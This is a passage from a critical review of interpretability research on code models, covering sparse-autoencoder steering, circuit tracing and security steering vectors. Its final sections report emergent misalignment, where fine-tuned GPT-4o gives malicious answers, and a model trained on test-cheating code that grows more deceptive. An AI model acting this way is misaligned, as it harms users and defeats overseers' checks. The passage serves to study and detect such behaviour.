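The model would end up with about 16 fewer correct programs, and its pass rate would fall from 29.9% to about 28.4%. This is partly because Tahimic and Cheng chose the strength that fixed the most programs, without counting the ones it broke.

They suggest steering only when their error-predicting feature flags a likely failure. If the rates above stayed the same, this would fix more programs than it broke only if more than 14.66/(14.66 + 4.04) = 78% of the flagged programs were incorrect, but only 70% are.

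The 4.04% is also weak evidence that the feature represents correctness. Tahimic and Cheng report that the fixes are statistically significant, but one of their two comparisons is with no steering. Without an intervention, Gemma writes the same program every time, so any fix is significant compared with a rate of zero. The other comparison uses a control feature, 4801 from layer 1, which doesn't separate correct from incorrect code. In a later experiment, removing this control feature fixed 5.5% of the incorrect programs, more than steering with the "correct" feature did. Removing a direction isn't strictly comparable to steering, but the result shows that an apparently irrelevant change can repair a few percent of a weak model's programs.

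One repaired program shows how this might happen. When asked to count the characters in a string, Gemma first wrote a single line that gave every character a count of zero. With steering, it wrote a loop that counted them correctly. The tokens that feature 11225 promotes most are spaces, tabs and comments. Tahimic and Cheng see the contrast between these tokens and the improved program as a reason to trust steering over lists of promoted tokens. Alternatively, the feature may make Gemma more likely to spread its answer over several lines, which would sometimes replace an inadequate one-line answer with a working solution. Researchers could test this by counting how often steering lengthens a program and checking whether it fixes any programs without lengthening them.

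### Removing the "correct code" feature

Orthogonalization had a much larger effect. When Tahimic and Cheng removed the direction of feature 11225, Gemma failed on 83.6% of the problems it had previously solved, compared with 19.0% when they removed the control feature. They conclude that feature 11225 is necessary for generating code.

The effect is strikingly large, but the control is too weak to show that feature 11225 is special. The control is a single feature from layer 1. Activations change a great deal between layer 1 and layer 16, so a direction from layer 1 may carry little information that the later layers use. The control feature could also fail to separate correct from incorrect code because it is never active on these prompts, in which case removing it might take away very little. A better control would be a few dozen features from layer 16 that are active about as often and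 as strongly as feature 11225. If removing a typical one broke 80% of the correct programs, we would learn nothing specific about correctness from the result.

Even with a better control, showing that the direction is necessary for writing code would not show that it represents correct code. After the removal, Gemma often wrote only comments or nothing at all, as one would expect if the direction helps the model produce the line breaks and indentation that every multi-line Python function needs.

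### The attention result

Tahimic and Cheng also steered with feature 2853 from layer 25, which they had selected for incorrect code. They searched for a strength that would break programs while keeping the text similar to the original, and chose 287, about ten times the strength used for the "correct" feature. The output became a repeated "8". The feature mostly promotes tokens that are versions of "eight", so it probably has little to do with errors. The control feature also ruined the output at this strength.

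They then compared how much the last token of the prompt attends to each part of it. Steering with the "correct" feature raised the test cases' share of attention by 14.6 percentage points, and steering with the "incorrect" one lowered it by 12.7. The problem description's share fell in both cases. From this they conclude that success depends on attending to the test cases, and they advise putting concrete tests in prompts before detailed descriptions.

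Nearly half of that contrast comes from a model that can only write "8", and we can learn little from that state about how the model normally fails. The rest comes from steering that lowers the overall pass rate, so more attention to the tests went along with fewer correct programs. The two measurements also come from different layers. Adding a large vector to the residual stream could shift attention regardless of what the vector represents. Test cases may well matter more than descriptions. Removing each from the prompt separately and counting how many programs still pass would test this directly.

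### Adding and removing variable roles

Vasson and colleagues ran a more careful test with variable roles. They used SAE features associated with five roles in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, and had the models solve MBPP problems. For each problem, their program analyser labelled the roles in the benchmark's reference solution, in the model's normal program and in the program written under the intervention. They defined two scores:

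- Sufficiency is the share of programs that gain the role, out of those where the reference solution has it and the normal program doesn't.
- Necessity is the share of programs that lose the role, out of those where both the reference solution and the normal program have it.

To test whether a feature was sufficient, they added its direction at every token the model generated. They chose the strength of this addition on half of the eligible problems and tested it on the other half. To test whether the feature was necessary, they used orthogonalization to remove that direction. As controls, they used ten random features from the same layer for each feature.

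Steering rarely added a role. With one selected feature per role in Gemma 2 2B, the sufficiency scores above zero were only 0.10 to 0.19. But steering somewhat affected the syntax around a role. Steering with stepper features raised the share of programs that call `range` by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and by 9 in Gemma 3 4B, counting only programs that parsed both before and after steering. This suggests that these features make the model more likely to write the kind of code in which steppers appear, but do not reliably produce the role.

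Removal had a stronger effect, but few of the changed programs worked:

| Model | Cases with the role before removal | Role gone afterwards | Role gone and tests passed | Tests passed before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91 | 41 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 109 | 72 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 187 | 131 | 15 | 13 |

The last column counts only cases that are also in the column before it. A case is one feature tested on one problem, so the same problem can appear several times. The 187 cases for the largest model come from 63 problems.

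Vasson and colleagues compared how often removing or steering role features and random features changed a role in a program that still worked. Role features did so more often, by 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points for removal and 0.9 to 1.9 points for steering, but all six 95% confidence intervals included zero. Role features therefore have no clear advantage over random ones at changing how a program works while keeping it correct.

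This doesn't rule out that the models use the roles, because a program that loses a role it needs should fail its tests. The models were also weak to begin with. Gemma 3 4B solved only 14 of the 121 problems without any intervention, so not many of its programs could pass with one.

The stronger reason for doubt is that removing a feature seems to damage programs in general. For most-wanted holders in Gemma 2 2B, removing the selected feature eliminated the role every time (a necessity score of 1.00). But so did removing at least one of the ten random features, which would be easy to miss with a single control. The selected gatherer feature is a better candidate because removing it suppressed the role more than removing any of its random controls did. However, the pass rate also fell by 33 percentage points, so much of the effect may still be general disruption.

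In Gemma 3 4B, only 4 of 30 cases for gatherers and 11 of 48 for steppers had a valid program both before and after feature removal. Some programs were invalid even before removal, for example because the model had added a Java solution after the Python one. Among the valid programs from Gemma 2 2B, removing features for most-wanted holders reduced the share with an `if` statement by 35 percentage points. A drop is expected if these features support conditional updates, but any intervention that makes programs shorter would also remove `if` statements.

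Individual successes need the same caution. Gemma 3 4B normally wrote only `return 0` for one task, but steering with a feature for most-wanted holders made it write a search that keeps the most frequent item so far, and the program passed all three tests. Across 292 cases in the two smaller models, however, steering turned only eight failing programs into passing ones, and some of these repairs were unrelated to the intended role. For example, two of the repaired programs, which compute the volume of a cuboid and a product divided by a length, did not contain the role. As with the character-counting program, steering may sometimes just make the model write something other than an empty answer.

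### Directions learned from labelled code

Researchers can also steer without an SAE. With examples of secure and insecure code, the usual method is to subtract one average activation from the other:

*v* = (average activation on secure code) − (average activation on insecure code)

Adding *v* while the model writes should then make its code more secure.

In a small experiment, Vasson and colleagues compared SAE features with directions learned from labels, using a linear probe instead of a difference between averages. They gave the probe and SAE directions the same length, at 1%, 3% or 10% of a typical activation's length, and allowed a strength only if it caused no net loss of correct programs on twelve calibration problems. Not steering was best in ten of the eleven combinations of model and role that they completed. In the eleventh, most-wanted holders in Gemma 2 2B, the SAE feature added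 the role in four of five eligible programs and the probe in three. Only one of those programs passed its tests in each case, and a random direction also produced one. The probe direction was no better than the SAE feature on these roles.

The 2025 benchmark AxBench compared ways of steering Gemma 2 models towards a given concept in ordinary text. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAE features were not competitive.

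The most promising steering results on code concern security, and they come from labelled examples. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, learned a vector from just 50 pairs of secure and insecure Python snippets. They showed the model both snippets in a pair as options A and B, in varying order, and recorded the activation at the letter of the secure or insecure option. They then added the resulting vector to one layer, or subtracted it, while six models completed 91 programs in Python and C or C++. This table shows the percentage of programs that passed both the unit tests and the security checks:

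| Model | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.6 | 33.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.6 | 49.7 | 52.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.1 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.3 | 52.8 | 60.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 42.9 | 42.1 | 48.2 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 42.2 | 45.5 | 46.4 |

Subtracting the vector made the code clearly less secure for Mistral, DeepSeek and StarCoder2. This is a useful control because subtraction changes the model by the same amount as addition, in the opposite direction. If any disturbance of that size improved security, subtraction would have improved it too. DeepSeek's code became less secure even though it passed the unit tests about as often as without steering (80.6% against 80.3%). These results are closer to what one would expect from a concept the model uses than anything in the SAE experiments on Gemma. However, adding the vector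 improved security only modestly, and subtracting it had inconsistent effects on Llama 3.1 and CodeLlama.

Security and correctness can also conflict. A model can avoid insecure code by writing code that does nothing, and a security vector can disrupt the computations the model needs to write working code. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) addresses this with DuoSteer, which adds two vectors at once. The safety vector comes from pairs of safe and vulnerable programs that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for the same prompt. The correctness vector comes from pairs of safe programs, only one of which works, so it shouldn't just duplicate the safety vector.

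DuoSteer adds these vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. The output *o* of a head becomes

*o*′ = *o* + α*ₛvₛ*/σ + α*𝒸v𝒸*/σ

where *vₛ* and *v𝒸* are the safety and correctness vectors, the two α values set their strengths, and σ rescales each entry by how much it normally varies. Each vector applies only at its own set of heads, and few heads belong to both.

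Yan and Yao chose the heads by switching them off one at a time and measuring how much this changed the model's preference for safe over vulnerable code. They tested only the 256 heads from which a probe could best tell the two kinds of code apart. Among these, the probe's accuracy had almost no relation to the effect of switching the head off. Changing a concept where it is easiest to read may therefore have little effect, which is a good reason to distinguish between concepts that can be recovered from the model and concepts the model uses.

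The tests of the method covered five kinds of weakness, with 51 to 70 problems for each. A program analyser checked for vulnerabilities, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the programs were correct.

| Weakness | Vulnerable programs, before → after | Correct programs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (access to files outside the intended folder) | 32.9% → 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting (running an attacker's script in a web page) | 54.9% → 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% |
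| Code injection | 51.0% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% |
| Missing certificate checks | 5.9% → 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization (loading untrusted data as objects) | 64.7% → 0.0% | 58.8% → 94.1% |

DuoSteer worked well against unsafe deserialization. Instructions in the prompt about what to avoid also reduced these vulnerabilities, to 11.8%, but only 15.7% of the programs were then correct. DuoSteer did very little to reduce path traversal vulnerabilities, and it made more of those programs incorrect.

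These figures are probably too optimistic, because Yan and Yao picked the strengths and number of heads that worked best on the test problems. They describe the figures as the method's capacity rather than what a user should expect. When they chose the settings on separate data, DuoSteer still beat the unsteered model on four of the five weaknesses. They also repeated the main experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, where the combined score for safety and correctness improved on all five.

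Neither DuoSteer nor the 50-pair vector was compared with an SAE feature on the same problems, so the results don't prove that labelled directions are better for security. The gap between these results and the Gemma experiments could be partly due to differences between the concepts, because replacing an unsafe function with a safe one is a local change, while a variable's role involves several lines that have to fit together.

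A direction that steers well also needn't represent a single concept. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) studied ten kinds of mistake in code that uses cryptography, such as choosing the outdated hash function SHA-1 instead of SHA-256. They built 48,000 pairs of programs in four languages, with the programs in each pair differing only in the relevant choice, and subtracted the activation for the insecure program from that for the secure one. The resulting vectors for the same mistake were fairly similar across languages (average cosine similarities of 0.61 to 0.69 in five models), but vectors for different mistakes in the same language were nearly perpendicular (0.10 to 0.13).

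Lu and colleagues nevertheless found one direction per model that improved security overall. They scaled all the vectors to the same length, because the largest average change was 14 to 23 times the smallest and would have dominated a plain average. They found the main directions in which the vectors varied and picked the one that aligned with the most kinds of repair. Adding it raised the share of secure choices by 5 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model.

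In a test on new programs, the shared direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.32 to 0.34 with the individual repairs, so it accounts for about a tenth of a repair vector's squared length. The direction is useful for steering, but the repairs are nearly perpendicular to one another, which suggests that the models represent these security decisions largely separately. An SAE might find separate features for a random key, a longer key and a newer hash function, but none for "secure cryptography".

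## Evidence from tracing how features affect one another

Changing a feature can show that it affects the generated code, but not how. If weakening a feature makes a model leave out the conditional update in `largest`, the feature could help the model recognise the comparison, choose the variable to update, or write the assignment. To tell these roles apart, researchers need to know which earlier features activate it and which later features it affects. They call a chain of such links from the prompt to the next token a circuit.

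### From SAE features to transcoders

Training an SAE on each layer doesn't identify the links between features in different layers. An SAE's loss favours few active features per token, but Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* that it doesn't favour few connections between features. A feature after an MLP may therefore depend slightly on very many features before it.

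An earlier method, sparse feature circuits, looks for the strongest connections anyway. Farnik and colleagues describe it as a development of activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a model's activations and measure the effect on a chosen task. Patching thousands of features one by one is slow, so researchers estimate the effects from slopes. Marks and colleagues applied this approach to SAE features in 2024. The effect of an earlier feature on a later one is roughly

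effect = (strength of the earlier feature) × (change in the later feature per unit of the earlier one)

The slope in this formula depends on the input. For example, an MLP neuron might output max(0, *p* + *q* − 1), where *p* is the strength of a "comparison" feature and *q* is 1 inside a loop and 0 outside. For a comparison of strength 0.8 inside a loop, the neuron outputs 0.8 and the slope is 1, so the estimated effect is 0.8. Outside a loop, the output and slope are both 0, so the comparison has no effect. Researchers who traced only a program with the comparison inside a loop would overstate the connection, and those who traced only a program with it outside would miss the connection.

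Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, address this by replacing the MLP. A transcoder has an encoder, a decoder and a sparsity penalty, like an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from its input:

loss = ‖MLP(*x*) − *ŷ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

Here *x* is the MLP's input and *ŷ* is the transcoder's output. An SAE feature describes part of an activation at one place, while a transcoder feature describes part of what the MLP does. In the example, a transcoder could learn a feature for "comparison inside a loop", which would be active only in the first program. The condition would then determine how strongly the feature activates, and the feature's connections to later features could stay fixed.

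For two transcoder features on the same token, the contribution of the earlier one to the later one's score is

contribution = *z* × (*a* · *r*)

where *z* is the earlier feature's strength, *a* is the direction it writes (from the decoder) and *r* is the direction the later feature reads (from the encoder). If *a* is (0.6, 0.8) and *r* is (0, 1), the dot product is 0.8 for every program. The contribution is 4 when the earlier feature has strength 5, and 1.6 when it has strength 2. If the information has to move from one token to another, the contribution also depends on how strongly the model attends to the first token, which varies with the text.

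Transcoder features don't seem to be harder to understand than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Of these, six transcoder features and 16 SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

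Farnik and colleagues train two SAEs together, one on an MLP's input and one on its output, and penalise connections between their features. The connections became much sparser in trained Pythia models than in randomised copies. Sparse connections are therefore better evidence of something the model learned than good automatic descriptions are, because features of random networks can also get good descriptions.

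### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic extended this approach to whole models. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced every MLP in a small 18-layer model with these features, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly demanding because the researchers excluded tokens that the original model predicted with at least 80% confidence.

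To study a particular prompt, they add back the transcoder's error at each place and fix the attention pattern (how strongly each token attends to the others) at its original values. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the original output for that prompt. An attribution graph shows the substitute's computation. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. Each edge gives the direct contribution of one node to another, and the edges into a feature add up to its score before the threshold.

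Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. Pruning typically leaves a graph with a tenth of the nodes that explains 20% less of the behaviour. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which people then group and label by hand.

In one example, their model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right first letters, and from there to the output. A similar graph for `largest` could start from a prompt that ends just before `best = x`. If the model uses the role of `best`, the graph might have a path from the comparison to a feature for replacing the best value, and from there to the token `best`.

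Such a graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the substitute could reach the same output in a different way. Researchers therefore change a feature in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found that the changes generally matched the predictions, with some deviations.

The trace stops wherever the transcoder has failed to capture the computation, because error nodes have no incoming edges. The graph also includes the information that moves between tokens, but not the reason the model attends to one token rather than another. In the acronym example, "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it mainly affects attention. This is a serious gap for code, where the model often has to find a function's definition or the last assignment to a variable. A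 graph for the earlier `bar` example could include information arriving from `foo` without explaining how the model found `foo`.

A graph is also valid for only one prompt. The fixed connections between features apply to all prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues found them harder to interpret because of interference. Even testing a circuit on many prompts may miss failures. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports that pruned circuits for closing quotes and brackets repeatedly came close to exact but failed on one or a few new inputs.

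### Predicting errors from the shape of a graph

Anthropic released a library for tracing open models in May 2025. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) says the library's graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used open tracing tools to predict whether lines of generated code are correct. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B wrote solutions to MBPP problems in Python and to translated versions in Java and C++. The researchers built a graph for each line, using one transcoder per layer, and GPT-4o judged whether the line was correct.

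They summarised each pruned graph with statistics such as the number of features, the influence of the error nodes, the density of connections and the length of the shortest path from prompt to output. They also included the model's confidence in its next token. A classifier made of decision trees then predicted GPT-4o's judgment. The baselines mostly used the model's confidence or the way its activations changed during generation. This table gives the AUROC:

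| Test language | Trained on the same language | Trained on another language | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.799 | 0.554 (Java), 0.532 (C++) | 0.514 |
| Java | 0.681 | 0.622 (Python), 0.587 (C++) | 0.575 |
| C++ | 0.722 | 0.593 (Java), 0.571 (Python) | 0.591 |

The classifier clearly beats these baselines when trained and tested on the same language, but it loses most of that advantage when transferred to another. On C++, the classifier trained on Java performs about as well as the best baseline, and the one trained on Python performs worse. He, Zhao and colleagues describe the transfer as robust, but they compared the transferred classifiers only with the probability of the most likely token. The results don't support their claim that errors have a universal structure across languages.

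Even within Python, the classifier would be little use for finding nearly all errors. To catch 95% of the faulty lines, it has to flag 78% of the correct ones. In the full Python dataset, 18.4% of lines are faulty. In a sample of 1,000 lines with the same proportion, the classifier would catch 175 of the 184 faulty lines and also flag 635 correct ones.

The labels may have made the task easier than it looks. The researchers told GPT-4o to mark the first violation and every line after it as wrong, so lines labelled wrong become more common towards the end of a program. The classifier also receives the total number of active features, which grows with the length of the text. It could therefore do fairly well by estimating the line number. This would also fit the rise in AUROC from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines, which the researchers attribute to richer internal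 activations. A baseline that uses only the line number would test this.

They also don't say whether they kept each program's lines together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the classifier may have trained on near-copies of the test examples, usually with the same label. They didn't test a probe on the original activations either, so the results don't show that building the graphs was necessary. Because the statistics don't identify the features, a high score wouldn't show which programming concepts the model had got wrong.

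The intervention comes closer to identifying a concept. In a binary search, the model wrote `high = mid`, which can cause an infinite loop. The researchers traced this to a feature they interpret as "greedy matching". When they set the feature to zero, the model wrote `high = mid - 1` and the function worked. But this is one selected case, and they don't report setting random features to zero, which can also repair a program by chance.

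### Models with sparse parts built in

An attribution graph could also reveal dependencies between lines, for example through an edge from a variable's definition to a feature active where the program uses the variable. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sequences*, used an SAE-like component for such dependencies, but they built it into a new model instead of examining an existing one. In the first two layers, tokens can attend only to others on the same line. Later, the model takes the vector *x* of the line break before each line and computes

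*c* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*), *d* = *Dc*

It adds *d* to every token on the next line, in place of the usual information about each token's position. The vector *d* represents how the line depends on earlier code. The component has an encoder, a decoder and an L1 penalty, but it isn't an autoencoder in the usual sense, because Zhang and colleagues train it to help predict the next token rather than to rebuild *x*.

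The researchers trained the model on passages of 512 tokens and tested it on passages of up to 4,096. It predicted long passages better than models with six other ways of handling position, and solved more problems on the HumanEval benchmark. Later layers depend on these features by design, which partly answers whether the model uses them. But that doesn't establish that a particular feature represents a function call or a condition, or show whether an ordinary language model has such features.

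*CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) also studied a model designed to be sparse, an eight-layer transformer for Python. It looked for circuits of neurons, not SAE features, for 106 constructs and built-in objects, and combined results from 63,800 prompts to avoid relying on a single one. Some prompts contained a keyword without its usual syntax. For syntactic constructs, up to 62.5% of the most active neurons in the middle and late layers responded to the construct but not to the keyword alone. Circuits for built-in objects depended almost entirely on the token. Keyword-only prompts are a useful control for graphs of code, because a path that starts at `for` may reflect the word more than the loop.

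### What a feature reads and what it writes

Tracing relies on the difference between the direction a feature reads and the direction it writes. Liu and Deng, in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare both with the model's token vectors. The writing direction gives the list of promoted tokens described earlier, and the reading direction gives the input tokens that tend to activate the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues used the reading direction to interpret a GPT-2 transcoder feature without looking at any text. Its top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish surnames.

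The two sides can give very different results. In Llama 3.1 8B, hardly any SAE features in the early layers promoted a coherent group of tokens, but more than half did in the last layer. On the input side, coherent groups were common in the early layers and very rare after the first third of the network. The trend is more informative than the exact shares, which depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer. An early feature for the keyword `for` could therefore have a clear input side but promote a list of tokens that looks like noise.

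They tested the output side by switching off 100 features per layer, each on the prompt where it was most active. Each feature was paired with a control feature of matched size that had no coherent output. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, switching off the tested feature changed the score of its top token more than switching off the control did. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. The weights can predict an effect on the output, at least for features with coherent promoted tokens and on prompts where those features are most active.

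Other features may matter because they direct attention. A feature can change which earlier tokens a token attends to, or how much later tokens attend to it. For example, a feature active on a function's name might help the model find the function's definition without directly making any output token more likely. Liu and Deng estimate both effects from the weights of the next attention layer, which could supply some of the information that attribution graphs leave out.

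A feature's effect can also change from one prompt to another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed each feature in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed. They used three types of SAE on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Few features had the same kind of effect every time.

The researchers distinguished value-like features, which carry fixed information such as the country a city is in, from pointer-like features, which support an operation such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The effects of value-like features more often followed a pattern, though usually one with several directions, while the effects of pointer-like features were mostly scattered. The researchers selected the two groups by different methods, which may explain part of the difference.

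Many programming concepts are probably closer to pointers. Suppose a feature helps the model update whichever variable holds the best value. Removing it might lower the score of `best` by 2 in one function and the score of `longest` by 2 in another. Written as changes to the scores of (`best`, `longest`), the effects are (−2, 0) and (0, −2), which are perpendicular. The feature does the same job both times, but a researcher who compared token scores would find no consistent effect. Vasson and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring whether the program loses the variable's role.

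### Reusable parts of a program without an SAE

*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that models reuse abstract parts of programs, though it doesn't involve SAEs. The paper separates what a program computes, its language, and its strategy (recursion or iteration). The researchers let a model process a request, then stopped it from attending to the description while it wrote the program. The strongest coding models often still succeeded, using information they had already moved to the formatting instructions at the end of the prompt.

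That information is in the keys and values the model stores for each token. Keys affect how much later tokens attend to a token, and values are what they take from it. Christensen and colleagues edited this stored state with averages. To turn a request for the sum of a number's digits into one for their product, they computed

edit = average over other languages of (state for product − state for sum)

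Adding this edit to the state for a digit sum in Java should make the model write a digit product in Java, even though no Java prompt contributed to the edit. A program counted as a success only if it passed six unit tests.

Edits to the function, the language and the strategy generally worked in Gemma 4 31B, two other transformers and RWKV-7, a recurrent model. Edits derived from other languages had most of the effect of edits derived from the same language. Changing the function and language together also worked well, but changing all three at once was much harder. The same edits failed in Pythia 6.9B, which had little training on code. The successful edits are strong evidence that the models use the edited representations, because the edited models produced working programs with the intended change. But the main tests covered only four simple functions, and the prompts used to make the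 edits described each function in exactly the same words as the prompts used to test them.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the models an example program and transferred only the stored state to a new prompt. Gemma 4 31B wrote a correct program in 32 of 40 cases, none identical to the example. When it could still attend to the example, it copied the program in 39 of 40 cases. Gemma's transferred state therefore seems to contain more about the computation than about the exact text. This doesn't hold for RWKV-7, which reproduced the example in 35 of 40 cases after the transfer.

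Strategy and language aren't completely separate. An edit for iteration taken from Haskell made Gemma write valid Java, but the style was closer to Haskell than that of the Java it wrote when asked directly for iteration. A single SAE feature for "iteration" might miss this interaction between strategy and language. Changing that feature would also be a much narrower intervention than these edits, which change keys and values at several tokens and layers at once.

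## Evidence from AI developers' studies of their own models

Most of the experiments on code described so far used open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, many of which struggle with short programming tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic can examine far more capable models and have published some of their findings. They mostly studied how a model is inclined to behave, such as whether it will give harmful advice or take risks with a user's files, so their results have less to do with loops and variables than those from small models.

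### A feature that rises after training on insecure code

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with insecure answers. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and used an SAE to look for what the training had changed inside the model.

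Their SAE has 2.1 million features, 64 of them active per token. They trained it on the middle layer of the base version of GPT-4o and then kept it fixed while they compared models:

1. They ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and calculated how much each feature's average strength had changed.
2. They ranked the features by their increase and kept the top 1,000. The ranking averages over nine models trained on obviously wrong answers, most of them about subjects such as health and law.
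3. They steered with each of the 1,000 and kept the ten that had the most control over malicious answers.
4. They read the text that most activated these ten and listed the tokens they promote.

The feature with the strongest effect was tenth in the ranking. It is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others relate to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice, and none of the ten labels mentions code.

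Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues limited the strength of these changes so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. The increase in the feature's activation also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were insecure code or bad health advice, although the models still gave no malicious answers in the test. Malicious answers appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that several of the features whose activation fell most relate to a helpful assistant and affect the model's good behaviour.

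This is good evidence that the feature controls one effect of training on insecure code. But the test questions are about things like quick ways to make money, so the results don't show whether the feature is active while GPT-4o writes an insecure function, or whether subtracting it would make the function safer.

The feature doesn't seem to simply represent insecure code. Its activation barely rose when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable human-written functions from PrimeVul. This may be because an assistant that gives a user insecure code fits a malicious character better than a programmer who makes an ordinary mistake does. The comparison is limited, though, because training on human-written data also made the model incoherent within 5 to 10 steps.

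In the other experiment, researchers took the model trained on insecure code and retrained it on about 120 correct examples of either secure code or health advice. Malicious answers fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice, but the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often. Insecure coding can apparently persist after the broader misbehaviour has mostly stopped, so a feature that controls one does not necessarily control the other.

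Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated by altering, skipping or hardcoding the unit tests had a weaker effect. The model gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions, but it became more deceptive in other tests. The toxic persona feature's activation also rose, though less than after training on insecure code.

The SAE helped find an explanation nobody had specified in advance, which is consistent with Peng and colleagues' argument about discovery. Wang and colleagues say it led them to the explanation faster than simpler methods. But the SAE wasn't needed to control the behaviour. They cite Soligo and colleagues, who found a direction with a similar effect by subtracting average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that theirs was an easy case, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was and the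 fine-tuning was brief and narrow.

### Attributing one completion to features

The features that change most between two models need not be the ones behind a particular answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore studied pairs of completions that one model had written for the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without. They estimated each feature's effect on a completion as

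effect ≈ −(*g* · *a*) × ((*h* − *h̄*) · *a*)

Here *h* is the activation at a token of the prompt, *h̄* is the average activation over many prompts, *a* is the feature's direction, and *g* is the gradient of the loss on the completion with respect to *h*. The result approximates how much the loss would rise if the activation's component along *a* were set to its average. A positive effect means the component made the completion more likely.

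Suppose a model sometimes answers a request for a database query safely and sometimes unsafely. The component along one feature's direction is 3, and its average is 1. If the slope *g* · *a* is −0.2 for the unsafe query and 0.1 for the safe one, the effects are 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and −0.1 × 2 = −0.2, respectively. The difference of 0.6 means the feature favours the unsafe query.

Both queries follow the same prompt, so the activations on that prompt are identical and only the slopes differ. Attribution can't predict which query the model will write, but it can show which features push the model towards each one, which Tahimic and Cheng's detector can't do.

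Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on 35 pairs from a model trained to give false health information and 148 from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. They did not test it on code. In both cases, the 100 features with the largest difference in effect included more that could steer the behaviour than the 100 with the largest difference in activation. The same feature ranked first in both cases. It is active on heated political argument, and steering with it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Because it affects two such different behaviours, it probably represents something broader than either, such as an extreme tone.

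The formula leaves out the SAE's encoder, so a feature can have an effect even when its strength is zero, as with orthogonalization. The formula also assumes that the slope stays about the same all the way to the average.

### Features active during coding tasks

The clearest published example of large models' features tracking what code does comes from drawings written in SVG, a language that describes pictures as code. An update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes features in models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that are active on parts of these drawings. The same feature is active on the eyes of a face made of typed characters, on eyes in SVG, and on eyes in prose in various languages. A circle in the SVG code activates this feature only when the circle is inside a larger structure that activates features for faces. The addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet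 likewise needs more than a keyword to activate it.

Developers also examine features while their models carry out longer tasks, and report some of the results in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. An automated pipeline compared pairs of texts to find features for chosen concepts, such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. Anthropic then sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged any in which one of these features was stronger than its 99th percentile in a reference set.

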